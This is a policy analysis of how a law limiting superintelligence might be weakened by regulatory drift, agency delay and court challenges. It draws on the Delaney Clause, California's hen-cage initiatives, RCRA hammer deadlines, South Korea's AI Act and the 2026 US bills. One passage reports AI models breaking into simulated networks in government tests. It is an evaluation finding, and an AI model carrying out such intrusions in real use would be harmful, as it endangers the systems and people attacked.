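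Those risks are very small. If all 240 million or so Americans had used the red dye at the rates the panel assumed, it would have caused at most about 27 cancers over their lifetimes. The orange dye would have had roughly a 1% chance of causing a single case.

The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled "with some reluctance" that the clause had no exception for them. The House committee had heard scientists propose almost exactly the discretion that the FDA was claiming, and had rejected it. After the lawsuit began, the FDA also argued that a dye with a trivial risk doesn't "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The court rejected this too, because the FDA had already found, after careful tests, that both dyes caused cancer in animals.

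Industry had a part in this, because the cosmetics trade association had applied for approval of both dyes. But the FDA had rejected the association's argument that the animal tests were inappropriate, and a separate panel of government scientists assessed the risks. It seems more likely that officials sincerely thought the ban had become unreasonable than that industry had captured the agency.

The judges also noticed that the clause could make people less safe. A company that couldn't use a dye with a 1-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one that didn't cause cancer but was poisonous in some other way, with a risk of 1 in 10 million. So it isn't obvious which side was faithful to the law. The FDA had a decent case if the law's purpose was to protect people's health, but was undermining it if the purpose was to take the decision away from officials.

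The text still left some room for interpretation. In *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984), the Sixth Circuit let the FDA approve a green dye that contained a cancer-causing impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. The court gave the FDA's interpretation "considerable deference", which a court would no longer do, but an AI regulator could still find a similar gap. For instance, if a law banned any "system" that could copy itself to other computers, a developer might argue that its model couldn't do so without separate software tools, and that the tools weren't part of the system.

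### Saccharin, pesticides and Red No. 3

Congress has changed course on the clause more than once. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, after a study found bladder tumors in rats. Diabetics and dieters protested, and within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label. The D.C. Circuit suggested that legislators had accepted an absolute rule for dyes partly because they thought dyes had little value, whereas saccharin had millions of users. Superintelligence has no users yet, which is a reason to ban it early, but clauses on precursor systems that cover today's chatbots could provoke the same reaction as the saccharin ban.

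Pesticides were a harder case. The clause covered residues that became concentrated in processed food, such as tomato paste, but not residues on the raw tomatoes. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in the 1980s that processed foods accounted for only about 20% of the cancer risk it attributed to pesticides in the diet. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to excuse tiny risks, as the FDA had, and lost in court in 1992. Four years later Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause and instead required "reasonable certainty of no harm" for residues in raw and processed food alike, generally with an extra tenfold safety margin to protect children. Elected legislators made this change by a public vote, as Flemming had said they should, though supporters of the old rule could call it a retreat.

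The 1960 law let dyes already on sale, including Red No. 3, a cherry-colored dye used in candy and cakes, stay on the market provisionally for two and a half years while companies tested them, and it let the FDA extend that period. The FDA was still extending it for some uses of Red No. 3 in 1987, when Public Citizen failed to persuade the D.C. Circuit to stop the extensions. In 1990 the FDA concluded that the dye caused thyroid tumors in rats and ended its use in cosmetics. Its approval for food was permanent, so ending that took a separate decision. The FDA announced in 1992 that it intended to revoke the approval, according to Devine News' *FDA revoked authorization for Red Dye No. 3 this year*, but people went on eating the dye for decades.

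The FDA acted only after the Center for Science in the Public Interest and others, including Public Citizen, petitioned it in 2022. FDA's *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025) grants the request while agreeing with most of the scientific objections to it. The tumors appeared in male rats through a hormonal process to which people are much less sensitive. Rats showed no related harm at 35.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, about 140 times the highest estimated human intake of 0.25 milligrams. The FDA concluded that the dye met the ordinary safety standard but that the agency had to ban it anyway. FDA (2025) added in its public announcement that the evidence doesn't support claims that the dye puts people at risk. Food companies have until January 15, 2027 to stop using it, almost 37 years after the FDA ended its use in cosmetics.

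So the clause kept officials from exercising discretion when someone took them to court, but it did much less to make them act. The FDA did not carry out a clear statutory command for more than three decades.

An AI law could copy the clause's structure by requiring a regulator to refuse permission whenever an approved test finds that a system has a particular ability. Officials could then judge the test but could not decide that the ability was acceptable. They would need a test that experts accept, as experts already accepted animal studies in 1958. A regulator that disliked the result would probably argue about what counts as a finding, as the FDA did with the word "induce".

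### California's hens

California voters passed Proposition 2 in 2008 with about 63% of the vote. From 2015, farmers could not keep egg-laying hens, breeding pigs or veal calves for most of the day in a way that stopped them from lying down, standing up, fully extending their limbs or turning around freely. A hen had to be able to spread both wings without touching the cage or another hen. The initiative didn't say how many square inches this required or put any agency in charge of working it out. Breaking the law was a minor crime, so local prosecutors and judges would have to decide how much space was enough.

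The Humane Society of the United States, which led the campaign, said that hens had to be cage-free. Some egg producers thought that a larger cage with perches and nest boxes would be enough. One farmer sued, arguing that nobody could tell what the law required. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015, reasoning that people can observe and measure a hen's wingspan and turning circle. That reasoning was sensible for hens, but it would not apply to a ban on superintelligence, which nobody can measure in this way.

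In 2013 the state's agriculture department issued a rule to reduce salmonella in eggs, which required at least 116 square inches for each hen in most shared cages. The rule wasn't an official interpretation of Proposition 2, but it gave the only figure available, and many producers built to it. In practice, they treated Proposition 2's requirement that hens be able to turn around as a minimum floor area. The figure also matches the European Union's minimum for cages with perches and nests. Researchers at the University of California, Davis filmed hens and found in 2014 that one needed about 204 square inches to turn around. Hens in a large cage share space, so 116 square inches each might let every hen turn at some point in the day, though hardly all of them at once.

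The campaigners put another measure to the voters. Proposition 12 passed in 2018 with almost the same share of the vote as the earlier one, and it added floor areas and a cage-free housing requirement to the law.

| Rule | Applied from | Minimum space per hen | Cages allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common industry guideline before 2015 | – | 67 square inches | Yes |
| Proposition 2 | 2015 | No number | Disputed |
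| State egg-safety rule | 2015 | 116 square inches | Yes |
| Proposition 12, first stage | 2020 | 144 square inches | Yes |
| Proposition 12, second stage | 2022 | 144 to 216 square inches, depending on the housing | No |

The cage-free figures come from guidelines that an egg producers' trade association published in 2017. Proposition 12 names that edition, so the association can't loosen the law by revising its guidelines. The initiative also covers food sold in California from animals kept elsewhere, so producers who sell there can't avoid the rule by keeping their animals outside the state.

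Proposition 12's specific numbers drew political opposition. The Humane Farming Association, an animal protection group, campaigned against the measure because it allowed cages until 2022 and gave each hen as little as one square foot. The earlier text, which had no numbers, had not provoked that dispute.

Proposition 12 specified floor areas, but it still needed regulations on matters such as how farms in other states would prove that they complied. It required two state departments to finish the regulations by September 1, 2019, and they finished on September 1, 2022. In the meantime, egg producers could work from the floor areas in the law, while pork sellers persuaded a court to delay enforcement against them because the regulations were missing.

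The two votes were ten years apart, and cages did not become clearly illegal until seven years after Proposition 2 took effect. A campaign against superintelligence that made the same mistake might not get a second chance.

### Two cases are not a rate

People know about the Delaney Clause and the hen laws because someone fought over them in court or at the ballot box. If officials quietly stop enforcing a ban and nobody sues, researchers may find no record of it. Bans that work as intended also attract little attention. Both examples had organized supporters with lawyers, so they may make drift look easier to correct than it usually is. But both are known partly because something went wrong, which could make drift look more common than it is. Two hand-picked cases can't show which of these errors is larger.

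To estimate properly how often regulators keep to a ban's purpose, researchers would take a random sample of all federal prohibitions from some period, such as the 1970s. They would identify each ban's purpose from the records of its passage before looking at what happened next, then check the rules after ten and thirty years. Bull's study of major rules is a partial model, but it graded only the statutes and didn't follow what the agencies did with them.

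### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, left most of its technical content to a presidential decree and to guidelines from the science ministry. Eichen writes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the Act gives "scant detail" about the extent of its duties or who has to meet them. For example, the Act requires developers of very capable systems to assess and reduce risks over the system's lifetime, but leaves the definition of those systems to the decree.

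According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the ministry set the threshold at 10^26 operations of cumulative training computation. This is ten times the European figure. A system must apparently also use the most advanced technology of its day and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, the government believed that no model in the world met the criteria, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026).

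The duty that the Korean legislature had passed applied to nobody on its first day, and the computation threshold probably doesn't explain that by itself. Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Either the Korean government didn't accept outside estimates of this kind, or the other conditions excluded the model.

Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* differs from other accounts in saying that the signed decree left out the draft's safety provisions. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's announcement a month earlier that it would finalize the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). It also doesn't fit what officials told reporters that week about how the safety criteria worked.

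Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, thinks the ministry deliberately weakened the law. Min's main complaints in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, written about the draft, are the high threshold, a long period without fines, and the ministry's decision not to use its power to add to the list of high-risk uses. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and companies face it only if they ignore an order to correct a violation. The period without fines is to last at least a year.

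Whether this counts as drift depends on what the legislature wanted. The Act's full title puts the development of AI before the creation of trust, and much of the text is about helping the industry. The deputy minister in charge, Kim Kyeong-man, told reporters that "the goal is not to stop AI development through regulation". The ministry had two aims to choose from and gave priority to growth, as the Act allowed. Campaigners who want a strict limit could take this as a warning about putting one in a law that mainly promotes the technology.

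Some Korean legislators already want to tighten the Act, and others want to loosen it. The Korean news report *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine bills to amend it between late June and early August. One would let the government designate high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety, because its sponsors consider the present safety system inadequate. Other bills would loosen the Act, for example by dropping the labeling duty when AI is used only for simple photo editing. In November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should generally revise the Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). The decree may therefore change before the government has fined anyone under it.

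### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, shortly after President Biden's executive order on AI. Its early plans covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the institute its present name and a new mission. Lutnick said that national security had served for too long as a pretext for regulation and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

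The center was to be the industry's main government contact for testing and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules. It would concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Superintelligence might not count as demonstrable, because it doesn't exist yet.

The testing changed less than the name did. The center kept the institute's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and went on examining models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, so an engineer who tested models for hacking skills in 2024 could have been doing much the same job in 2026. The center also published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's.

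Horn and Shepsle described this kind of redirection. It was unusually easy here because no statute had created the institute or defined its purpose, so the new administration didn't have to repeal anything. If Congress had written the mission into law, Lutnick could not have replaced it with an announcement, though a new director could still have chosen different priorities.

The White House then changed direction again. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, his administration placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, a senior South Korean official, later warned that such controls could return at any time and cited them as a reason for Korea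 to build its own models. In September, the President again talked about winning the race to superintelligence.

Supporters of strict limits may have liked the June decision, but it rested on existing executive powers, and officials could lift the restriction as quickly as they had imposed it. An agency that follows the President closely will tighten and loosen its rules as the President's position changes.

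Some scholars would give the agency more independence from politicians. Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that moderate insulation can bring policy closer to what most voters want. A President's views are likely to differ somewhat from the majority's, and an agency that only partly follows each President will change its policy less from one to the next. The argument is about averages over many presidencies, so it is less reassuring for a ban that a single lapse could defeat. White House review of independent commissions also makes such insulation harder to achieve.

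### Petitions and lawsuits

Under American administrative law, anyone with an interest can petition an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule, and some statutes add stronger rights. The food law lets people submit evidence and ask FDA to repeal a dye's approval, as the Red No. 3 petitioners did. FDA notes that its 2018 ban on several synthetic flavorings, also under the Delaney Clause, followed a petition.

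The Clean Air Act of 1970 introduced the citizen suit, which lets anyone sue a polluter for breaking the rules, or sue the head of the EPA for failing to perform a duty the law makes mandatory. Because of that limit, the right to sue a regulator is more useful when the law is precise. If a law requires the regulator to prohibit training runs above 10^26 operations, a citizen can show a judge that the regulator hasn't done it. But if it requires the regulator to prevent superintelligence by appropriate means, almost any decision is arguably appropriate.

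An AI citizen suit would also have to meet the federal courts' injury requirement. They hear a case only if the person suing has suffered a concrete injury or soon will, and Congress can't remove that requirement. Someone who lives beside a refinery can point to the smoke, but it is much harder to show an injury from a training run that has hurt nobody so far. Congress could borrow from the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that such people may bring a case, though some judges doubt on other grounds that the arrangement is constitutional.

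The other problem is secrecy. The Red No. 3 petitioners could read the rat study because a journal had published it in 1987. Outsiders usually can't see how many operations a company has used or what its internal tests found, so they would need published reports or protected whistleblowers before they could sue. Even then, a court can usually only order the regulator to do what the law requires. Companies can also sue when they think a rule is too strict.

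### After the campaign wins

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms after they became law. Airline deregulation lasted because it changed the industry. Some old airlines failed, new ones built their businesses around open competition, and few companies wanted the old system back. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but left the same lobbyists and committees in place, and Congress soon began to create new loopholes. On this view, a reform survives when enough people have organized their lives or businesses around it.

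Farmers who spent money on larger pens and cage-free barns would lose part of their advantage if Congress overrode Proposition 12, and some have opposed bills that would do so. The Delaney Clause had no such businesses behind it and relied on a few consumer groups that stayed involved for decades. One of them, Public Citizen, sued over dyes in the 1980s and signed the Red No. 3 petition in 2022. It also signed the September 2026 letter asking the Senate for binding AI standards.

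A superintelligence ban looks weak by Patashnik's standard. The companies it stopped would keep their engineers, data centers and investors, and would profit enormously from repeal. The main beneficiaries would be ordinary people who might never know that the ban had protected them. Clauses that force a strict rule into effect after a missed deadline can help at the start, but the ban would still need supporters 20 years later. Campaigners would have to find businesses that gain from the limit. The most likely are firms that sell narrow AI tools, such as those for medical imaging or chip design, because a general system could make their products worthless.

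## Delay, lawsuits and what applies until the rules exist

When a broad AI law leaves the technical limits to an agency, nobody can enforce those limits until the agency has written them and they have survived any court challenges. Until then, developers can keep building unless the law itself prohibits it.

### How long American rules take

In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 58 standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took more than seven years on average to issue, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. GAO attributed this partly to a growing number of procedural steps, changing priorities and the strict test that courts apply to OSHA's evidence.

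Some rules took much longer. Claims Journal's *Critics Say OSHA Takes Too Long on Safety Rules* (2012) notes that OSHA had studied silica dust, which causes lung disease and cancer, since 1974 without proposing a new rule. OSHA issued one in 2016.

OSHA may be unusually slow. In 2009 GAO looked at 16 rules from other agencies and found that they took about four years on average. EPA finished five major rules on hazardous waste between 1986 and 1990, each within ten months of publishing a draft. Congress had threatened severe consequences if EPA was late.

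AI has recently moved faster than any of these agencies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs simulated company networks for AI agents to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On December 1, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest network in every completed run. Nobody was actively defending that network, and a setup error gave the models extra access, so the result doesn't mean they could take over any real company.

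If an agency had sent a draft rule on AI hacking to the White House in April, and the reviews, comment period and final wait took their full 300 days, the rule would take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. The agency would have written it with much weaker models in mind. At OSHA's average pace, work on a rule issued today would have begun in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

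Some rules can stay useful even when AI progresses quickly. A list of specific hacking tests could go out of date in months, while a limit on training computation might last for several years. But a rule against superintelligence has to be in place before somebody builds one, and nobody knows when that could happen.

### What a court would ask

Suppose Congress passed a law with one working sentence: "The Secretary of Commerce shall prevent the development of unsafe superintelligence." If the Secretary ordered a developer to stop training, the developer would almost certainly sue.

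The developer could argue that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. The Constitution gives that power to Congress, so a law that delegates must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld, by 6 to 3, a program in which telephone companies pay for service to rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount and set no maximum. The majority required Congress to make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, but not to set a maximum.

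The one-sentence law states its policy clearly, but its limits are vague because neither "unsafe" nor "superintelligence" has a settled meaning. The Supreme Court would probably still uphold it, since it has accepted instructions as loose as regulating in the "public interest". Congress could make the law easier to defend in court by describing the forbidden abilities and listing what the Secretary must consider.

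A developer would have a better chance under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants didn't let EPA shift the whole country away from coal.

The Court had applied similar reasoning to OSHA a few months earlier. The workplace safety law lets OSHA issue emergency standards without the usual procedure. Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* (2012) reports that OSHA had not used this power since 1983 because the required evidence was so hard to assemble. In November 2021, OSHA used it to require vaccination or testing for 84 million workers. The Court blocked the rule about ten weeks later,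 although the law is meant to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions". A general duty to keep AI safe might not support a drastic rule either.

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about tariffs. Six justices agreed that a 1977 emergency law that lets the President "regulate" imports doesn't let him tax them. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. Roberts also refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine, or to exempt tariffs because they affect foreign affairs. Calling an AI ban a national security measure therefore might not protect it from the doctrine.

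Roberts said that when Congress has clearly given Presidents the power to impose tariffs, it has named tariffs in the law, usually as "duties". It has also capped them, in one law at 15% for 150 days, and often required an investigation first. The 1977 law did none of this for tariffs.

Congress would settle the largest question itself by voting to prevent superintelligence, so the dispute would be about means. If the Secretary used the one-sentence law to license every data center, or to stop all training above 10^25 operations, a judge could doubt that Congress had granted so much power with the word "prevent". A law saying that the Secretary "may prohibit training runs" would be much harder to challenge in court.

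The parties would also argue about what "superintelligence" means. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If the agency decided that a system is superintelligent when it beats experts in most fields, a judge could conclude that the best reading is a system that beats all of humanity working together. The agency would then have no authority over anything weaker.

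Congress can reduce this risk by expressly telling the agency to define a term, since courts must respect such a grant within its limits under *Loper Bright*. But if the law let the Secretary define superintelligence in any way, it would be more likely to fail the intelligible-principle test. Congress would do better to write the core of the definition itself and delegate the measurements.

A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. A ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence might fail that test, so Congress could reserve prison terms for people who knowingly exceed a published limit or defy a written order.

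A clause that followed this advice might read:

> No one may train an AI system with more than 10^26 operations without a license from the Secretary. The Secretary may refuse a license, or order a training run to stop, after finding that the system is likely to outperform human experts in most fields and that its developer has not shown that it can control the system. The Secretary must define by rule how to count operations and how to test for these abilities, and may lower the limit but not raise it.

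This would be easier to defend than the one-sentence law, but legislators would have to agree on a number and a burden of proof before voting. It would also be narrower, because a developer that found a way to build superintelligence with 10^25 operations would need no license until the Secretary lowered the limit.

Private standards bodies and verifiers face a related constitutional problem. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court allowed a private company to help run the telephone program because the FCC made the final decisions. A private verifier would be harder to defend in court if it could refuse permission to train a model and no government official could overrule it.

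### Commissioners the President can fire

Some supporters of a broad mandate want an independent commission to write the rules. The Supreme Court made it much harder to set one up on June 29, 2026, when it ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

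Congress can still regulate how a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. For example, a law could allow the President's party only three seats on a five-member commission and require four votes to loosen a limit on AI. If the President fired the other two members, the remaining three still couldn't loosen the limit. The President would have to find replacements willing to vote for the change and get the Senate to confirm them.

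The same voting rule could backfire if the commission needed four votes to write its first limit. A President who disliked the law could fire two members and ensure that no limit ever took effect.

### Who gains from delay

Whether that tactic would work depends on what the law allows until the rule exists. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $1 billion a month. If the developer's duties begin only when the agency finishes its rule, each month of delay is worth $1 billion to the developer, and a $20 million lawsuit is worth filing even if it delays the rule by only a few weeks. If the law instead forbids the training run until the rule exists, each month of delay costs the developer $1 billion, and its lobbyists will press the agency to hurry.

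The default also changes the effect of a court order. If a judge suspends a licensing rule, developers can train without a license under a lenient default but can't train at all under a strict one.

Many laws use a lenient default. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI when the standards were late, and most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would take 18 months to start. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a strict default. A strict default is easier to defend in court if Congress writes it into the statute as a number. A developer couldn't argue that an agency had exceeded its powers or ignored public comments, because no agency would have made the decision. The developer would have to show that the statute itself was unconstitutional.

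But a strict default stops harmless projects along with dangerous ones. The delay also harms patients who would have benefited from a better medical model, and they can't apply for a permit themselves. Officials who oppose all advanced AI could prolong the ban by never finishing the rule, without having to defend that choice in public. Legislators can limit this harm by applying the default only to new training runs, so that people keep the tools they already have.

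One option between the two is a general duty. OSHA can enforce a duty on employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" even if it has no standard for a particular danger, and an AI law could impose a similar duty from its first day. It would work best for dangers that experts already understand, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. A regulator would find it harder to prove that superintelligence was a recognized hazard of a particular training run, because nobody has seen a superintelligence cause harm.

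Congress has also let officials act quickly for a limited time. In 1984 it allowed the Attorney General to ban a new drug after 30 days' notice if necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The ban could last up to 18 months while officials worked on a permanent one. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991, though it left open whether Congress must give more guidance when it delegates the power to create crimes. An AI regulator with a similar power could stop a training run within weeks, but it would first have to know the run was planned.

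### The 1984 ban on land disposal of hazardous waste

A hammer provision gives an agency a deadline to write its rules, and if the agency misses it, a severe restriction takes effect automatically. Congress put several in a 1984 hazardous waste law because it no longer trusted EPA to act without them.

According to *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill 1991), Congress told EPA in 1976 to regulate hazardous waste within 18 months. The Carter administration gave the work little money, EPA missed the deadline, and a citizens' lawsuit forced it to act. It issued most of the rules in 1980 and the rest in 1982. By then the Reagan administration was trying to cut regulation, and top EPA officials were caught up in a scandal over alleged favoritism. Hill was a lawyer at EPA, so he knew the program well but wasn't a neutral observer.

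The 1984 law set dates on which it would become illegal to put various kinds of untreated hazardous waste in or on the ground.

1. EPA could set a treatment standard for a type of waste before its date. Companies could then bury that waste once they had treated it to the standard.
2. If EPA set no standard in time, the full ban applied. A company couldn't bury the waste even after treating it as well as any standard would have required.
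3. A company could escape the ban by showing, "to a reasonable degree of certainty", that nothing hazardous would leave the site for as long as the waste stayed dangerous.
4. EPA could postpone the ban for up to two years if the country didn't have enough treatment plants.
5. Companies couldn't get around the ban by storing the waste indefinitely.

If standards were missing, a full ban applied to the first two groups of waste and the last one. For the two groups in between, companies could keep using landfills with modern liners until May 1990 if they certified that no practical treatment was available.

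The task involved roughly 550 wastes and five deadlines, according to *EPA Cancels Invitations to Its Own Program* (1994). The draft and publication dates below come from EPA's *Chronology of Rules and Regulations Published in the Federal Register* (2020).

| Waste | Deadline | Draft rule | Final rule published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 8, 1986 | January 14, 1986 | November 7, 1986 |
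| Liquids on a list borrowed from California | July 8, 1987 | December 11, 1986 | July 8, 1987 |
| First third of the rest | August 8, 1988 | April 8, 1988 | August 17, 1988 |
| Second third | June 8, 1989 | January 11, 1989 | June 23, 1989 |
| Last third | May 8, 1990 | November 22, 1989 | June 1, 1990 |

Hill concludes that the hammers worked, because EPA issued all five rules on time. The last three were published after their deadlines, but EPA had already issued them. It announced the last one on the day it was due.

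That record is a little less impressive than it sounds, because EPA left many wastes in the middle groups without standards until the end. EPA's press release (1990) said the last rule covered 349 listed wastes, more than 60% of the roughly 550. The agency had put off much of the work until the deadline that carried the full ban, which is further evidence that it responded to that threat.

The strongest evidence comes from wastes that EPA identified as hazardous after 1984. Congress gave EPA six months to set a standard for each one but imposed no ban if it missed the deadline. EPA admitted in *Land Disposal Restrictions Phase III* (1996) that it had missed the deadline for some of these wastes, and that an environmental group had sued and won a new schedule. For example, EPA listed the used linings of aluminum smelting pots as hazardous in 1988 but didn't set a standard for them until 1996.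 Since the same agency was doing similar work under the same law, the lack of a ban probably explains much of the difference. Some of the difference may instead be due to EPA taking staff away from this work to meet the deadlines that did carry a ban.

### What the deadlines cost

The last rule covered wastes that are dangerous because they burn, corrode or react violently. EPA's draft had warned against diluting them. Adding enough water to a flammable waste stops it from catching fire but doesn't remove any toxic chemicals in it. The final rule allowed dilution for most of these wastes anyway. Needleman (1994), in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, says EPA left the toxic chemicals for later because it lacked time and was under pressure from the hammers.

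Environmental groups and waste treatment companies sued. In *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1992), the D.C. Circuit upheld much of the rule but struck down the dilution standard for flammable and corrosive wastes. It also sent back the standards for lead and chromium because EPA's data didn't support them. EPA published replacement standards for some of the flammable and corrosive wastes in May 1993, three years after the deadline.

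More time might not have produced better rules. EPA took more than seven years on the aluminum waste standard, and the same court threw it out in 1998 because the laboratory test behind it didn't predict what happened in a real landfill. Still, the dilution rule is good evidence that rushing did harm, because EPA identified the problem in its own draft and then didn't fix it.

The ban also took effect more slowly than scheduled. EPA used its power to grant extensions, so the last rule wasn't fully in force until May 1992. Even then, EPA had to allow more time for contaminated soil and debris. Owners of some mixed radioactive waste had no way to treat it and couldn't legally bury or store it, so EPA had to publish a policy in 1991 on how it would handle these violations.

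The law was also expensive. EPA estimated that the last rule alone would cost companies $350 million to $440 million a year. By 1996 the agency complained that the law made it regulate some diluted wastewater with very small risks while more serious problems waited. Congress removed that requirement the same year. But the law did make companies treat millions of tons of waste that they would otherwise have put untreated into landfills, ponds and wells.

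### A hammer for AI

Besides threatening EPA with a ban, the hazardous waste law required treatment that "substantially" reduced the danger, so judges could reject a standard that fell short of the statute. When a court struck down a standard, the ban on burying that waste came back. Environmental groups therefore had a good reason to sue over a weak rule, while a company that got a whole standard thrown out might have been left with no legal way to dispose of its waste.

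An AI law with a hammer (a default that applies if the agency misses its deadline) but no minimum standard for the rules would be much easier to defeat. A Secretary could meet the deadline by issuing a few permissive rules, which is also a weakness of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Congress could prevent this by requiring any licensing rule to meet a stated level of safety and by reinstating the pause if a court strikes the rule down. The people suing would still have to show the kind of injury that federal courts require.

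Judges might hesitate to bring back a pause on a whole industry. They can instead send a rule back to an agency for repair while leaving it in force. After the 1992 ruling, EPA and the environmental groups argued over which parts of the waste rule the court had struck down. An AI law could remove that doubt by stating that a license issued under an unlawful rule is suspended until the agency replaces the rule.

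EPA also had an easier technical problem. Courts let it base its standards on the best treatment shown to work, so it didn't have to calculate a safe level of risk. Incinerators already existed, and engineers could measure what came out of them. Nobody has shown how to keep a superintelligence under control. If a hammer applied to superintelligence next year, an honest regulator might have no standard to publish, and the ban would stay in force. That would satisfy supporters of a ban, but it might not satisfy legislators who had voted for the deadline to get a licensing system.

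## Who would write the details under the American AI bills of 2026

Congress hasn't yet decided who will write the detailed rules for frontier AI, or what should apply until those rules are written. By early December 2026, its members had put forward three serious proposals. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block a dangerous one. Unlike the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, these bills would regulate frontier models without prohibiting superintelligence. None would override stronger state laws.

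### From one draft to three bills

The FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three, grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. The 269-page draft dealt with jobs as well as model safety and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

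The draft settled some questions that the EU left to others. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the bill defined, whereas European engineers are still working out what "acceptable" risk means. FPF points out that under the draft, an event could count as a critical safety incident even if it hurt nobody. But the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* notes that this would exempt a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence.

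Industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to parts of the draft bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. He makes the full argument in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

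Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of both "development and deployment" (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*). The new text removed the revenue minimum for basic reporting duties and cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. It would override state law only on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, though those are the main subjects of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a collection of praise from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor. Several contributors still asked for changes. The audit institute AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

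House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one with reporting and audit duties for advanced developers. None had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

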